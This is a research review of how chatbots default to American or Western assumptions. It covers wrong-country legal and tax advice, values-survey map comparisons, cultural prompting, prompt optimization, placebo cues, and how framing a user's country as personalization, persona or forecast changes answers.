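An answer for the right country may still be wrong for the user. Minimum wages, for example, differ between Canadian provinces and between American states. Wang and Suresh labeled answers only by country or region, so an answer that gave a user in Quebec the minimum wage of Ontario would count as Canadian.

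### Real questions instead of short phrases

A phrase like "Tax filing and payment procedures" resembles an encyclopedia title, so a model may respond with an overview of several countries, while the question "When do I have to file my taxes?" calls for a date. People also mention currencies, employers or visas, and can add details in a second message. Wang and Suresh say their prompts are diagnostic and do not represent what people really ask.

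In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) selected 3,077 English queries from collections of real chatbot conversations and used them to test GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without web search. GPT-5.4 mini judged the answers. An answer failed if the query gave no sign of the user's country and the answer relied on American agencies, laws or dollar amounts as though they applied everywhere. An answer that said it was specific to the United States passed.

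Without web search, 9.1% of the answers failed. This is below the 24% of English answers that used American rules in Wang and Suresh's audit, but the two figures measure different things. Many of the real queries, such as "Foods high in protein", have roughly the same answer in every country, and only 247 of the 3,077 were about law. The failure rate among questions that depend on the country must be higher than 9.1%, but the published results do not show by how much.

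The measure is also not very reliable. Two of the researchers labeled a sample by hand, and their agreement on American bias (kappa) was 0.28 at first and only 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements. For all the criteria together, it reached 0.79. People evidently find it hard to agree on when an American detail amounts to an American assumption, such as whether a price in dollars is a default or just an illustration.

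Although local rules are online, web search did not lower the overall failure rate, which rose to 13.1%. The rise could be noise, since Ceron and colleagues tested only whether search reduced failures. They found a significant reduction only for Gemini. A search engine can find the Canadian rule only if the query mentions Canada or the software knows where the user is.

### ChatGPT's answers to users in Canada

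An experiment in Canada tested the free version of ChatGPT five times on each of 72 prompts that named no country. The prompts covered ten institutional subjects and one about values. Answers to the institutional prompts often relied on American laws, agencies and procedures without identifying them as American. Answers about values emphasized community and public provision, which the study describes as familiar to Canadians.

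The study suggests that this combination increases users' trust, because an answer that sounds Canadian in its values makes the American institutions harder to notice. This is plausible, but it is an inference, because the experiment examined responses and not users. The answers about values also do not show that ChatGPT had recognized a Canadian user. The Logic, a Canadian business newspaper, reported on a different study in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok matched Canadian public opinion more closely than American opinion on subjects such as immigration and trust in government. A model with those tendencies might give the same communitarian answer to a user in Texas. The answers about institutions are better evidence of which country the model assumed, because an agency or a statute belongs to one place.

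### When the product supplies the country

Wang and Suresh accessed four of their seven models through the developers' own services, which can add instructions that customers do not see. Their results therefore describe the services as people use them and may not reflect the models alone.

A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Models are told the user is in the USA*, describes one such instruction. A developer asked GPT-5.5 "What country am I in?" and got an answer like "I don't know". With the web search tool switched on, the model replied, without running a search, that the user was probably in the United States. When asked for its source, it quoted a hidden line giving the user's estimated location as the United States.

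Models sometimes invent such quotations, but the data returned by OpenAI's server showed that the search tool's country had been set to the United States, although the developer had not set one. Marking the location as approximate, without naming a country, stopped this.

Someone in the thread replied that the behavior was "currently expected" and advised developers to set the location themselves. The reply does not show whether this person works for OpenAI, so it may not be the company's position. The developer answered that the advice does not help an application that has no information about where its users are.

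In the formula from the first section, a line like this is a false explicit cue. It pushes the weight on the United States close to 1 before the user has typed anything, so a weak hint such as British spelling is then unlikely to change the answer. A change to the product would remove the line, but better training data would not. Such a line might also have affected the search results in *WildSEEK*, which included a GPT model, but nobody has tested this.

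### What users report

People who expect poor answers in their own language often switch to English, which removes the one cue that might have pointed to their country. Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) reports the AI company's own survey of 81 people from more than 22 countries. About 83% said English was not their primary language, and 89.5% of these (about 60 people) switched to another language when using AI, usually English. They switched mainly because they expected better answers.

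Respondents to Cohere's survey said they would use AI more for legal and government tasks, among others, if it understood their culture better. One person asked in English for the average cost of a wedding and got estimates that bore no relation to prices in Egypt. The survey cannot show how common such experiences are, because Cohere recruited volunteers through social media and research communities, and half of them worked in technology or engineering. Cohere also sells language models to customers around the world.

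### Wrong-country advice and documented harm

The clearest individual case comes from CanadianSME's *AI Mistakes Accountants Are Fixing This Tax Season*. Darren Lewis, an accountant in Oakville, Ontario, described a business owner who was confident in a tax plan that an AI tool had suggested. The plan followed American tax rules and would not have worked for a Canadian resident, but Lewis noticed before the client used it. The article's material came from Dext, a bookkeeping software company that was launching its own AI assistant for accountants.

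Dext also paid for a survey of 500 Canadian accountants and bookkeepers. *Accountants are swamped with AI tax slop* (Balakrishnan, 2026) reports that 44% of those who had seen AI mistakes spent up to three hours a month correcting them, and another 38% spent four to ten hours. These hours cover AI mistakes of every kind. Most involved misread business expenses and payroll errors, and the published figures don't show how many came from applying another country's rules. CanadianSME adds that half of businesses had lost money through bad AI advice, but this figure seems to be based on what accountants said about their clients.

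Australian officials have warned about the same problem. In 2026 Anita Challen of the Australian Taxation Office told Information Age that a chatbot "could be drawing content about tax obligations or laws from outside of Australia". Jeremy Hirschhorn, also of the tax office, said in SmartCompany that an answer can be completely correct for one country and completely incorrect for another. Money magazine's *Can ChatGPT do your tax return?* notes that taxpayers remain responsible for the resulting mistakes. Neither official described a particular taxpayer who had suffered a loss.

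The British evidence is mostly about employment. Batten (2026), in *"AI said so" is no defence in an employment tribunal*, reports a warning from The HR Dept that employment contracts drafted with AI often draw on Irish or American material. The HR Dept is a network of consultants that sells advice to the small firms it was warning. HRreview's *AI claims clog Employment Tribunal as HR faces cost, delays and risk* quotes lawyers who see many inaccurate AI-written claims but do not attribute the inaccuracies to foreign law.

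Direct tests give firmer evidence of wrong answers, though not of harm. The Open University put six questions from its free law clinic to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Bing and Bard, all now long out of date. The chatbots' first answers often used American law, often without saying so. An employment lawyer at the law firm Withers found that mentioning the UK made ChatGPT's answers more specific and accurate, which suggests its default assumptions had caused part of the problem.

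For people in a mental health crisis, naming the country helped less. Researchers tested 29 chatbots with messages from a simulated suicidal user. Of the 23 that recommended emergency care, 18 first gave a number for another country, Scienceline reported. In Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, co-author Wojciech Pichowicz says that most of the bots gave American numbers and that only just over half gave the right one once they had the user's location. The remaining failures must have had another cause, such as the bot lacking the local number or giving a scripted reply regardless of country.

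Chatbot answers based on the wrong country's rules are well documented, and the Ontario client believed one, but any harm from them is mostly inferred. None of these tests and reports traces a penalty, a failed claim or an injury to such an answer. Wang and Suresh say these answers are likely to make people waste time, miss benefits or contact the wrong agency, but they did not study users.

### The cost of asking for the country

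Wang and Suresh's main remedy is for the chatbot to ask where the user is when the answer clearly depends on location. Before answering a legal question, the system described in *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and Huang, 2025) has the user select a location, which determines the applicable law. It then generates multiple-choice questions about other missing facts, so a user who does not know the legal vocabulary can still answer.

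The value of asking users which country they are in depends on how often the chatbot would otherwise guess wrong. If answering the question takes 10 seconds and acting on the wrong country's rules wastes 10 minutes, asking saves time overall when more than one user in 60 would otherwise get the wrong rules. The share is almost certainly above one in 60 for tax questions in English, but it is close to zero for questions about high-protein foods, where asking only annoys people.

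A legal assistant can ask for the user's jurisdiction every time because nearly all the questions it receives depend on it. A general chatbot has to recognize which questions depend on location. The models that Su and Cardie tested were bad at this, and most also judged many clear questions to be ambiguous. One real query in *WildSEEK*, "When was the first child labor law passed?", reads like a simple factual question but has a different answer in each country. A chatbot could interrupt users less by asking once and remembering the reply, but it might then mention their location where it is irrelevant.

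Users may not know which country's rules apply to their question. Someone who lives in France and works in Switzerland needs French rules for some questions and Swiss rules for others, so a chatbot that asks "Which country are you in?" could go on to give a confident answer based on the wrong country's rules. For a question about notice periods, it would be better to ask "Where is your employer?", but the chatbot needs some legal knowledge to ask that.

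Stating the scope of an answer avoids the extra turn that a clarifying question requires. "This applies to US federal taxes" is short and would probably have alerted the business owner in Ontario. But a Canadian would still have to write back to get the Canadian rule, and the notice helps only users who read it and realize that it excludes them. Wang and Suresh did not test notices or questions, and they call for studies of whether these help users spot a mismatch without adding to their work.

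## Comparisons with national value surveys

Questions about values have no agreed correct answers, so researchers compare a model's answers with people's survey responses. These usually come from the World Values Survey (WVS), which has asked people in many countries about their social, political, economic and religious values since the 1980s.

The World Values Survey (WVS) is usually summarized with the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places each country on two axes. As *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the map is based on ten indicators. The horizontal axis runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and political participation. A country's position on this axis depends mainly on answers about happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, homosexuality, and whether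 security matters more than having a say. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values, and a country's position on it depends mainly on answers about God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and whether children should learn obedience or independence.

### From ten answers to a distance

To place a model on the map, researchers ask it the same ten questions and tell it to reply only with a number or a listed option. They then score the replies as if they came from one more survey respondent. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure that most later studies follow.

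The researchers first put the ten answers on a common scale. They subtracted the survey's average for the question from each answer, then divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. For example, if people rate the importance of God at 7 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, an answer of 4 becomes −1.

Next they combine the ten numbers into two scores, using weights from a principal component analysis of the survey. This technique finds the weighted sums that capture as much as possible of the variation between respondents. The two scores together capture 39% of it, so most of the variation in people's answers to these ten questions does not appear on the map. A final step stretches and shifts the scores to fit the published map:

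x = 1.81 × first score + 0.38

y = 1.61 × second score − 0.01

A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions. The distance between a model and a country is the length of the straight line between them:

d = √[(x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²]

The following example uses invented coordinates. A model's answers place it at (1.6, 0.6) when the prompt names no country. Country A is at (−0.8, −1.2), so the distance is √(2.4² + 1.8²) = 3.0. When a researcher asks the model to answer as a person from country A, its answers move to (−0.2, −0.4), which reduces the distance to √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0. The table also includes country B, which was close to the model before the prompt named a country.

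| | Country's position | Distance, no country named | Model's position, country named | Distance, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | (−0.8, −1.2) | 3.0 | (−0.2, −0.4) | 1.0 |
| Country B | (1.9, 1.0) | 0.5 | (0.7, −0.6) | 2.0 |

The average distance can fall even when the fit for some countries gets worse. Here it falls from 1.75 to 1.5, although the fit for country B becomes four times worse.

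Distances from different studies are comparable only if the studies built their maps in the same way. For example, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) weights the components of each axis equally instead of using principal components, which changes the coordinates.

### Cultural prompting with five GPT models

Tao and colleagues proposed cultural prompting so that ordinary users could correct a model's cultural bias. An earlier test of the idea had covered only five countries. The 2024 journal version of their 2023 preprint reports results for five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, all long since superseded. They compared the models' answers with the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the WVS with its European counterpart. The comparison covered 107 countries and territories, after they dropped five countries with missing data.

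The default prompt began "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." For cultural prompting, the researchers added a country, as in "born in Thailand and living in Thailand". They used ten wordings of each prompt, replacing "average human being" with phrases such as "typical person" or "world citizen", and averaged the resulting positions. They tested GPT-3 with only one wording because OpenAI withdrew the model before they could try the others.

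All five models gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries when the prompt named no country. GPT-4o was nearest to Finland (a distance of 0.20) and Andorra (0.21), and farthest from Jordan (4.10) and Libya (4.00). The models were consistently on the self-expression side of the map but varied more between traditional and secular values.

Naming the country reduced the average distance for every model:

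| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries that moved closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The share of countries that moved closer does not measure how far they moved. That share was higher for GPT-3 than for GPT-4o, but GPT-3's average distance fell by only 0.28, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4o.

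For GPT-4o, the distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance did not fall for 31 of the 107 countries and territories. It rose most for Finland, from 0.20 to 2.43. The next largest increases were for Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland, which all started within 0.6 of the model and ended more than 2.2 away, followed by Taiwan, which rose from 2.40 to 3.94. All of these except Taiwan started so close to the model that almost any change would have made the fit worse, but that doesn't explain the size of the change. GPT-4o's answers as a Finn were about as far from Finland as its default answers were from the average country.

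### What the default position means

A model whose survey answers look Scandinavian can still give tax advice that assumes its users are American. GPT-4o's survey answers place it near Finland, but in the tests of legal advice and everyday facts, English-language answers leaned toward the United States. The United States is in an unusual place on the cultural map. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes it as more religious and nationalist than other industrial democracies, yet strongly self-expressive.

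The prompt also asks for an "average human being", so the model's answer should arguably fall near the middle of the world's population, and an answer near Finland does not. Such an answer may reflect what the model has learned about how people answer surveys, or what its developers rewarded in training, and the map cannot separate the two.

English prompts may contribute to the default, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested the effect of language on a related task, predicting how appropriate people in a named society consider everyday behaviors. In English, the models predicted smaller differences between societies than a survey had found. Repeating 30 scenarios for 16 societies in local languages removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall, depending on the model. But when the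 researchers combined four societies with four languages, the extra differences matched the survey better in only two of the four models.

Some of the distance that remains after cultural prompting comes from the method. Suppose 10% of people in one country and 45% in another say that most people can be trusted. The typical answer in both countries is that you need to be careful, so a model with perfect information about both could give that answer for each and miss both national averages. Tao and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer every time, which makes this problem worse. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that this setting misestimates how well models match WVS data, and that a stable estimate required about 100 sampled answers.

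### Open-weight models and optimized prompts

Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure on five open-weight models. When the prompt named no country, all five fell in a fairly small region on the self-expression side of the map, as the GPT models had. The developer's nationality may not matter much either. *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, a 2025 study of Chinese models that also used WVS questions, reports that American values persist in them.

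Eren and colleagues then tested whether software could write a better cultural prompt than a person. They compared their hand-written prompt, "You are a citizen of X," with prompts produced using DSPy, a tool that optimizes the wording of prompts. One model proposes instructions, and the model under test answers the ten questions with each instruction for a set of countries. DSPy calculates the average distance from the survey, keeps the instructions that bring the answers closest to it, and tries new variations.

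To check whether a prompt also worked for countries it was not tuned on, the researchers optimized it on 80% of the countries and measured distances on the remaining 20%. They did this five times, so that every country was in the test group once. They tried two optimization methods, each with a small and a large model proposing the instructions. The table shows the combination that did best overall, the MIPROv2 optimizer with the large model.

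| Model | No country named | Hand-written prompt | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The hand-written prompt reduced the distance for every model, and this optimizer reduced it further for four of the five. The other combinations did much worse. Across all four combinations and five models, only 8 of the 20 optimized prompts beat the hand-written one, and 4 of those 8 were for Llama 4. For Llama 3.3, the hand-written prompt beat all four optimized ones.

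The gains were largest for countries far from the default. With optimized prompts, GPT-OSS 120B moved 4.29 units closer to Jordan but only 0.14 closer to the United States. Both figures come from a calculation that included the countries used to optimize the prompts.

The optimized prompts transferred to new countries, but the ten questions stayed the same throughout. The optimizer could therefore have found wording that helps with these particular questions, such as advice to avoid the ends of a rating scale, without making the model better at representing a country. A stronger test would use survey questions that played no part in the optimization. Eren and colleagues describe the ten questions as a proxy and call for tests on longer tasks, such as summarizing policy documents.

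### Occupations instead of countries

People often give a chatbot a professional role without naming a country. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) used the same map and the same five open-weight models to test how such a role affects the answers. They replaced the country in the prompt with one of 234 occupations, as in "You are an average human being working as an accountant". For each occupation, they averaged the models' positions on the map and found the nearest of eight cultural regions.

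Most fields of work stayed on the self-expression side, clustered around Protestant Europe. Within that area, the occupation made a difference:

- Design, counseling, social services and computer science research were far toward self-expression.
- Accounting, insurance, intelligence analysis and cybersecurity moved toward secular values and were closer to the map's "Confucian" region, which includes countries such as Japan.
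- Police officers, judges and military officers moved toward the center of the map.
- Pastors and religious leaders moved strongly toward traditional values, in the direction of Latin America.

No occupation came close to the center of the African-Islamic region. A role can therefore shift the answers without removing the Western default.

The region names can mislead, because every point on the map has a nearest region. An accountant role near the Confucian region is more secular and less self-expressive than the other roles, but the model does not necessarily connect accountancy with East Asia.

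There is also no comparable human survey of these 234 occupations, so the shifts can't be checked for whether they are accurate or stereotyped. Real accountants may be more secular than real pastors, but it is unknown whether they differ as much as the models' answers do. The researchers used ChatGPT to list the occupations and caution that the results do not measure the values of people in those professions.

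### Whether the answers reflect a consistent outlook

All these studies treat a model's answers as evidence of a cultural outlook. The main objection is that the answers depend so heavily on how the researcher asks that there may be no stable outlook to measure.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 opinion questions with survey data from 15 countries. They changed the format of the questions in ways that should not affect the meaning, such as listing the options from "not at all important" to "very important" instead of the reverse, or asking for the text of an option instead of its number. All five models changed their answers significantly, and the average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

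In their clearest example, Khan and colleagues tested other researchers' claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. They asked the model to compare lives in 11 countries. It favored some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "No preference" in every comparison when they added a neutral midpoint. Several of the map's questions also lack a neutral option.

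The instability also appeared when Khan and colleagues had models choose between cover letters rewritten in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, a task that did not ask about values. The preferred style depended on details such as whether the prompt called the model a hiring manager or a career coach, and whether the model had to give reasons before its rating. Requiring reasons first caused the largest shift.

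They also asked the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and those of the country it was imitating was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries' answers. Optimizing the prompt with DSPy reduced the ratio to 1.94. Even then, a country's answers were on average closer to another country's than to the model's imitation of them.

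This looks much worse than the results of Tao and colleagues, but the two studies measure different things. Khan and colleagues compared answers question by question, while the map combines ten questions into two scores, so errors can cancel out. If a country scores +1 on one question and −1 on another with equal weight, a model that gets both backward still lands in the right place on the map. Some of the ratio may also arise because the model chooses one of four options, while a national average can fall between them.

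A close match on the map may not extend to other values. In a separate test, Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the groups from fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the result was close to chance. This was true of both real survey data and the models' answers, so it is a limit of narrow surveys in general.

### Cultural cues and placebos

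If almost any change to a prompt alters the answers, naming a country will too, whether or not the model has used what it knows about the country. Medical trials deal with a similar problem by giving some patients a placebo. *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from *MAPLE*, applied this idea to four models that are now old: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

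One study described an imagined person to language models by country, name, food or kinship term, which suggest a culture. As placebos, it used the person's disease, hobby, favorite programming language, favorite planet or house number. Each of the nine types of detail had 30 versions and five wordings. With each prompt, the models answered 50 questions from each of four collections, two on subjects that vary by culture and two on science and ethics, where culture was supposed to matter little. Each model gave 270,000 answers in total.

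A model that used the cues sensibly would vary its answers most when a cultural cue came with a cultural question. Only GPT-4 came close to this pattern. The other three models varied their answers about as much for placebo cues as for cultural ones. On science questions, where the answers should not have changed, naming India changed 7 of Llama's 50 answers and mentioning biryani changed 14.

One ethics question was whether it is acceptable to pick a neighbor's prized roses. When the prompt described someone learning the programming language Groovy, Llama replied that the statement was grammatically correct and therefore acceptable. When the prompt described someone learning Java, Llama replied that picking the roses was unacceptable.

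The preprint by Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the results cast doubt on cultural prompting in general, both for measuring bias and for correcting it. The published version limits the doubt about measuring bias to models that are not stable enough when a prompt contains arbitrary cues. GPT-4's results better support this narrower conclusion. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) made a similar comparison with GPT-4o and Claude. Real demographic details had more systematic effects than irrelevant ones, but the irrelevant details also changed the answers substantially, sometimes more than the real ones did.

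The placebo problem affects the map studies because the models' default position is near one edge of the map, and most countries are some distance away. Anything that pushed the answers toward the middle would bring them closer to most countries and farther from places like Finland, even if the country named in the prompt had no effect. Tao and colleagues compared each set of answers only with the country in the prompt, so their percentages cannot rule this out. A useful control would measure how close the answers for Brazil, for example, come to Jordan's position. A general drift toward the middle is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since GPT-4o ended up only 0.36 from Jordan, which is far from the middle, but it could account for many of the smaller improvements.

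### Averaging over wordings

Researchers usually answer the reliability objection by asking each question in several ways and averaging the answers, which reduces the effect of any one wording. Tao and colleagues did this with their ten prompts and found no systematic effect of particular wordings. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) averaged over five versions of each prompt. Scores on a values questionnaire varied moderately from one version to another, by 9.3% of their average, while decisions in concrete scenarios varied by only 2.5%.

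*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), the most direct test of the map, covered a dozen models from four parts of the world and separated random variation from the effect of rewording. The models still clustered near Western, English-speaking countries, which supports the general finding of Tao and colleagues. But individual models' positions were often indistinguishable from noise. Changing the tone of the prompt alone could move a model by 2.4 map units, about the distance between some countries. Claims that one model is closer to Sweden and another to Australia are therefore unreliable, even though both probably lean Western.

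Averaging answers across prompts cancels only the effects of features that vary between those prompts. The ten prompts that Tao and colleagues used differ in a word or two, such as "person" instead of "individual". All ten list the options in the same order and require a bare number as the answer, and details of this kind changed the answers in Khan and colleagues' tests. If a format shifts every answer in one direction, averaging over more synonyms will not remove the shift.

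A stable average also doesn't show that the model answers consistently. If a model rates the importance of God at 2 in half the wordings and 8 in the other half, the average is reliably 5, an answer it never gave. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) similarly notes that using more prompts leaves open whether a model's answer rests on any understanding of the question. Reporting the spread of the answers as well as their average would at least reveal when they differ this much between wordings.

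Changing the type of question can move a model's position as well. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tested small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. When they asked the survey questions directly, many replies were uninformative. With a detailed national profile in the prompt, Llama refused to answer 30% of the time, and 40% of Qwen's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10. They then turned the questions into dilemmas with two options. In one about religion, the model must support or oppose a company's proposal to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They measured the probability the model gave each option, so it could not refuse or choose the middle.

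All three models gave more secular and more self-expressive answers to the dilemmas than to the direct survey. It is unclear which result, if either, reflects the models' true position, because a dilemma brings in considerations that the survey question leaves out. A devout person, for example, can still prefer flexible holidays. When Dang and colleagues gave both the survey and the dilemmas to 65 people in Vietnam, the survey answers significantly predicted the dilemma choices on only six of the ten topics.

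### From national averages to individual users

Even if a model's survey answers matched a national average perfectly reliably, that would not show that it gives suitable advice to someone from that country. Tao and colleagues caution that people's answers to value surveys are somewhat related to their behavior, but that nobody can assume the same of a model. A chatbot whose answers to ten multiple-choice questions are close to Jordan's average may still suggest an American approach when a Jordanian user asks how to raise a problem with a manager, so researchers need to examine the advice itself.

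The average also describes few of the people surveyed. Cultural prompting asks for one "average human being" per country, and a model scores well by giving that person's answers to everyone. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) instead compares models with individual respondents to the European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel, to take social background into account as well as nationality. It also notes a dispute over whether such surveys measure values the same way across cultures. If they don't, any score based on them would be affected.

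A closer match to national survey answers would make a model's advice worse for some users. One of the ten questions asks whether homosexuality is ever justifiable. In a country where most people say never, a model that gives the same answer is closer to the national position. A gay man there who asks the model how to talk to his family needs advice that accounts for what his relatives are likely to believe, but the advice does not have to endorse those beliefs.

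## The user's country, a role or a forecast: how the wording of the context changes its effect

A prompt can mention Jordan to say where the user comes from, to give the model a Jordanian role, or to ask what Jordanians think. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, call these uses personalization, personas and forecasting, respectively. Cultural prompting, the method used in most of the map studies, gives the model a persona.

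Whether the context is given as the user's country, a role or a forecast should not change the answer to a factual question. In an example from Wedgwood and colleagues, a 20-year-old American woman is old enough to drive whether she asks about herself, the model plays her, or someone else asks about her. The wording should matter for questions about values, because a user who mentions being from Jordan has not asked for a typical Jordanian's opinion, as someone requesting a forecast has.

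### One question in four wordings

Wedgwood and colleagues selected 101 WVS questions that make sense outside a particular country, leaving out subjects such as the respondent's own health. They put them to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B for 13 pairs of language and country. These included Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, English for Great Britain, Kenya and the United States, and French for Canada. Each question came in four wordings:

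| Wording | Line added to the question, in the language of the pair |
|---|---|
| Language only | None |
| User's country | "I am from Jordan." |
| Role | "Answer as if you are from Jordan." |
| Forecast | "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" |

With one answer per combination, this gives 101 × 13 × 4 × 4 = 21,008 answers.

Every prompt ended with an instruction to use one of the listed options and, if unsure, to choose the one closest to "your view". This instruction doesn't suit a forecast, because the model's own view is irrelevant to it. The forecasts might have matched the survey better without the instruction.

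### How much of the gap each wording closed

The researchers compared each answer with the answers that WVS respondents gave in the same language and country. The gap between them runs from 0 to 1. For questions whose options have no natural order, it is the share of people who chose a different option from the model. For questions answered on a scale, it is the average number of steps between the model's answer and each person's, divided by the largest possible number of steps.

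The starting gap comes from the model's answer to the plain question in English. The *directional alignment* score is the change from there:

directional alignment = starting gap − gap with the new wording

A positive score means the answers moved closer to the survey. GPT-5.4 had a starting gap of 0.343. Stating the user's country reduced it to 0.336, a score of 0.007, or 2% of the starting gap. Asking for a forecast reduced it to 0.270, a score of 0.073, or 21%. The table gives this percentage for each of the four models, with a minus sign where the answers moved away from the survey.

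| Model | Language only | User's country | Role | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |

Forecasting worked best for every model except Claude, whose scores for the three country wordings were 0.018, 0.019 and 0.019. Differences that small are not meaningful with one answer per combination. Claude changed its answers more when forecasting than when it had only the user's country, but the extra changes brought them no closer to the survey.

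Because every comparison starts from English, the "User's country" column mixes the effect of the country with the effect of the language. This matters most for Qwen. Its answers moved away from the survey by 11% of the gap when only the language changed, but by 2% when the prompt also named the user's country. The comparison is rough because the language-only target was everyone interviewed in that language, not the people of one country. It still suggests that naming the country reversed most of the movement away from the survey caused by changing the language.

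### Why the gap cannot reach zero

A single answer cannot match a divided population. If 70% of a country says yes and 30% says no, the best single answer is yes, which leaves a gap of 0.30. On a four-point scale where 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% of people choose the four options in order, the best single answer leaves a gap of 0.23.

The percentages in the table therefore understate what the prompts achieved. Suppose the best possible answers would leave an average gap of 0.20. GPT-5.4 could then have removed at most 0.143 of its starting gap of 0.343. Its forecasts removed about half of that, and stating the user's country removed 5%. Wedgwood and colleagues do not report the actual minimum gap, although anyone could calculate it from the survey data.

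This also helps explain why a role had a much smaller effect here than on the cultural map, where it reduced GPT-4o's average distance by 35%. The map has no such floor when a model's combined scores can match a country's. Errors on different questions can also cancel out on the map.

The measure also favors uniform answers. In the country that divides 70 to 30, a model that always says yes has an average gap of 0.30. A model that says yes 70% of the time reproduces the national split, but its average gap is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The best forecast by this measure is the answer closest on average to everyone else's, so representing the minority does not improve a model's score.

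### What "I am from Jordan" asks for

The user-country prompt gives the user's country, followed by a request for the model's view. A model that gives everyone the same answer is following that request, so GPT-5.4's 2% is not necessarily a failure. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on how far a model should adapt here.

Adapting to the user's context can also lead to stereotyping. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on news events for users from nine American political groups. The prompts described the user's group, stated an opinion from the user, or did both. A model that shifts its stance because of the description alone must have inferred the user's opinion from their group, which Fu and colleagues call stereotyping. The models that shifted most in response to a stated opinion were not always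 the ones that shifted most in response to a description.

Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political role. The role changed a model's starting stance but had little effect on how far the user's details then moved that stance. In American politics, at least, describing the user and giving the model a role therefore have different effects.

A user who wants personal advice has more reason to expect an answer that takes their country into account. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) added lines such as "I am from India" to ten dilemmas about matters like arranged marriage and looking after parents. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all gave more family- and group-oriented advice when the prompt named a country.

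Across all the conditions, the advice was still 0.76 points more individualist on a five-point scale than the survey answers from the same countries. The difference was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was less individualist than the survey answers, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes in the training data. These figures are rough because they compare two other models' ratings of the advice with the national average on a single survey question, and good advice doesn't have to match majority opinion.

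### Which topics and countries improved

Forecasts improved most on religion and science, with scores of 0.187 for GPT-5.4 and Qwen and 0.175 for Gemini. The individual questions with the best results included those about the importance of God and the choice between freedom and security. Work and economic fairness came next for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Forecasts on trust in institutions, fair elections and corruption improved little, and Qwen's forecasts on trust and democracy moved slightly away from the survey results. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and failed to predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported.

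Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle large, visible contrasts between countries better than questions that require knowledge of particular institutions. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small models imitate respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. Trust in the police, parliament and the courts was among the subjects on which the main model did best, with correlations near 0.80 between its national averages and the real ones. This is still compatible with Wedgwood and colleagues' conclusion, because a correlation measures whether the countries are in the right order, not whether each country's level of trust is right, and Wang's models got the levels wrong.

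Jordan gained most from forecasts in three of the four models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested, and Egypt, India and China also had large gains. Great Britain, Canada and the United States gained least. GPT-5.4's scores for them were between 0.010 and 0.025, and Qwen's were negative. The map studies also found that countries far from the default gain most, while countries close to it gain little or lose.

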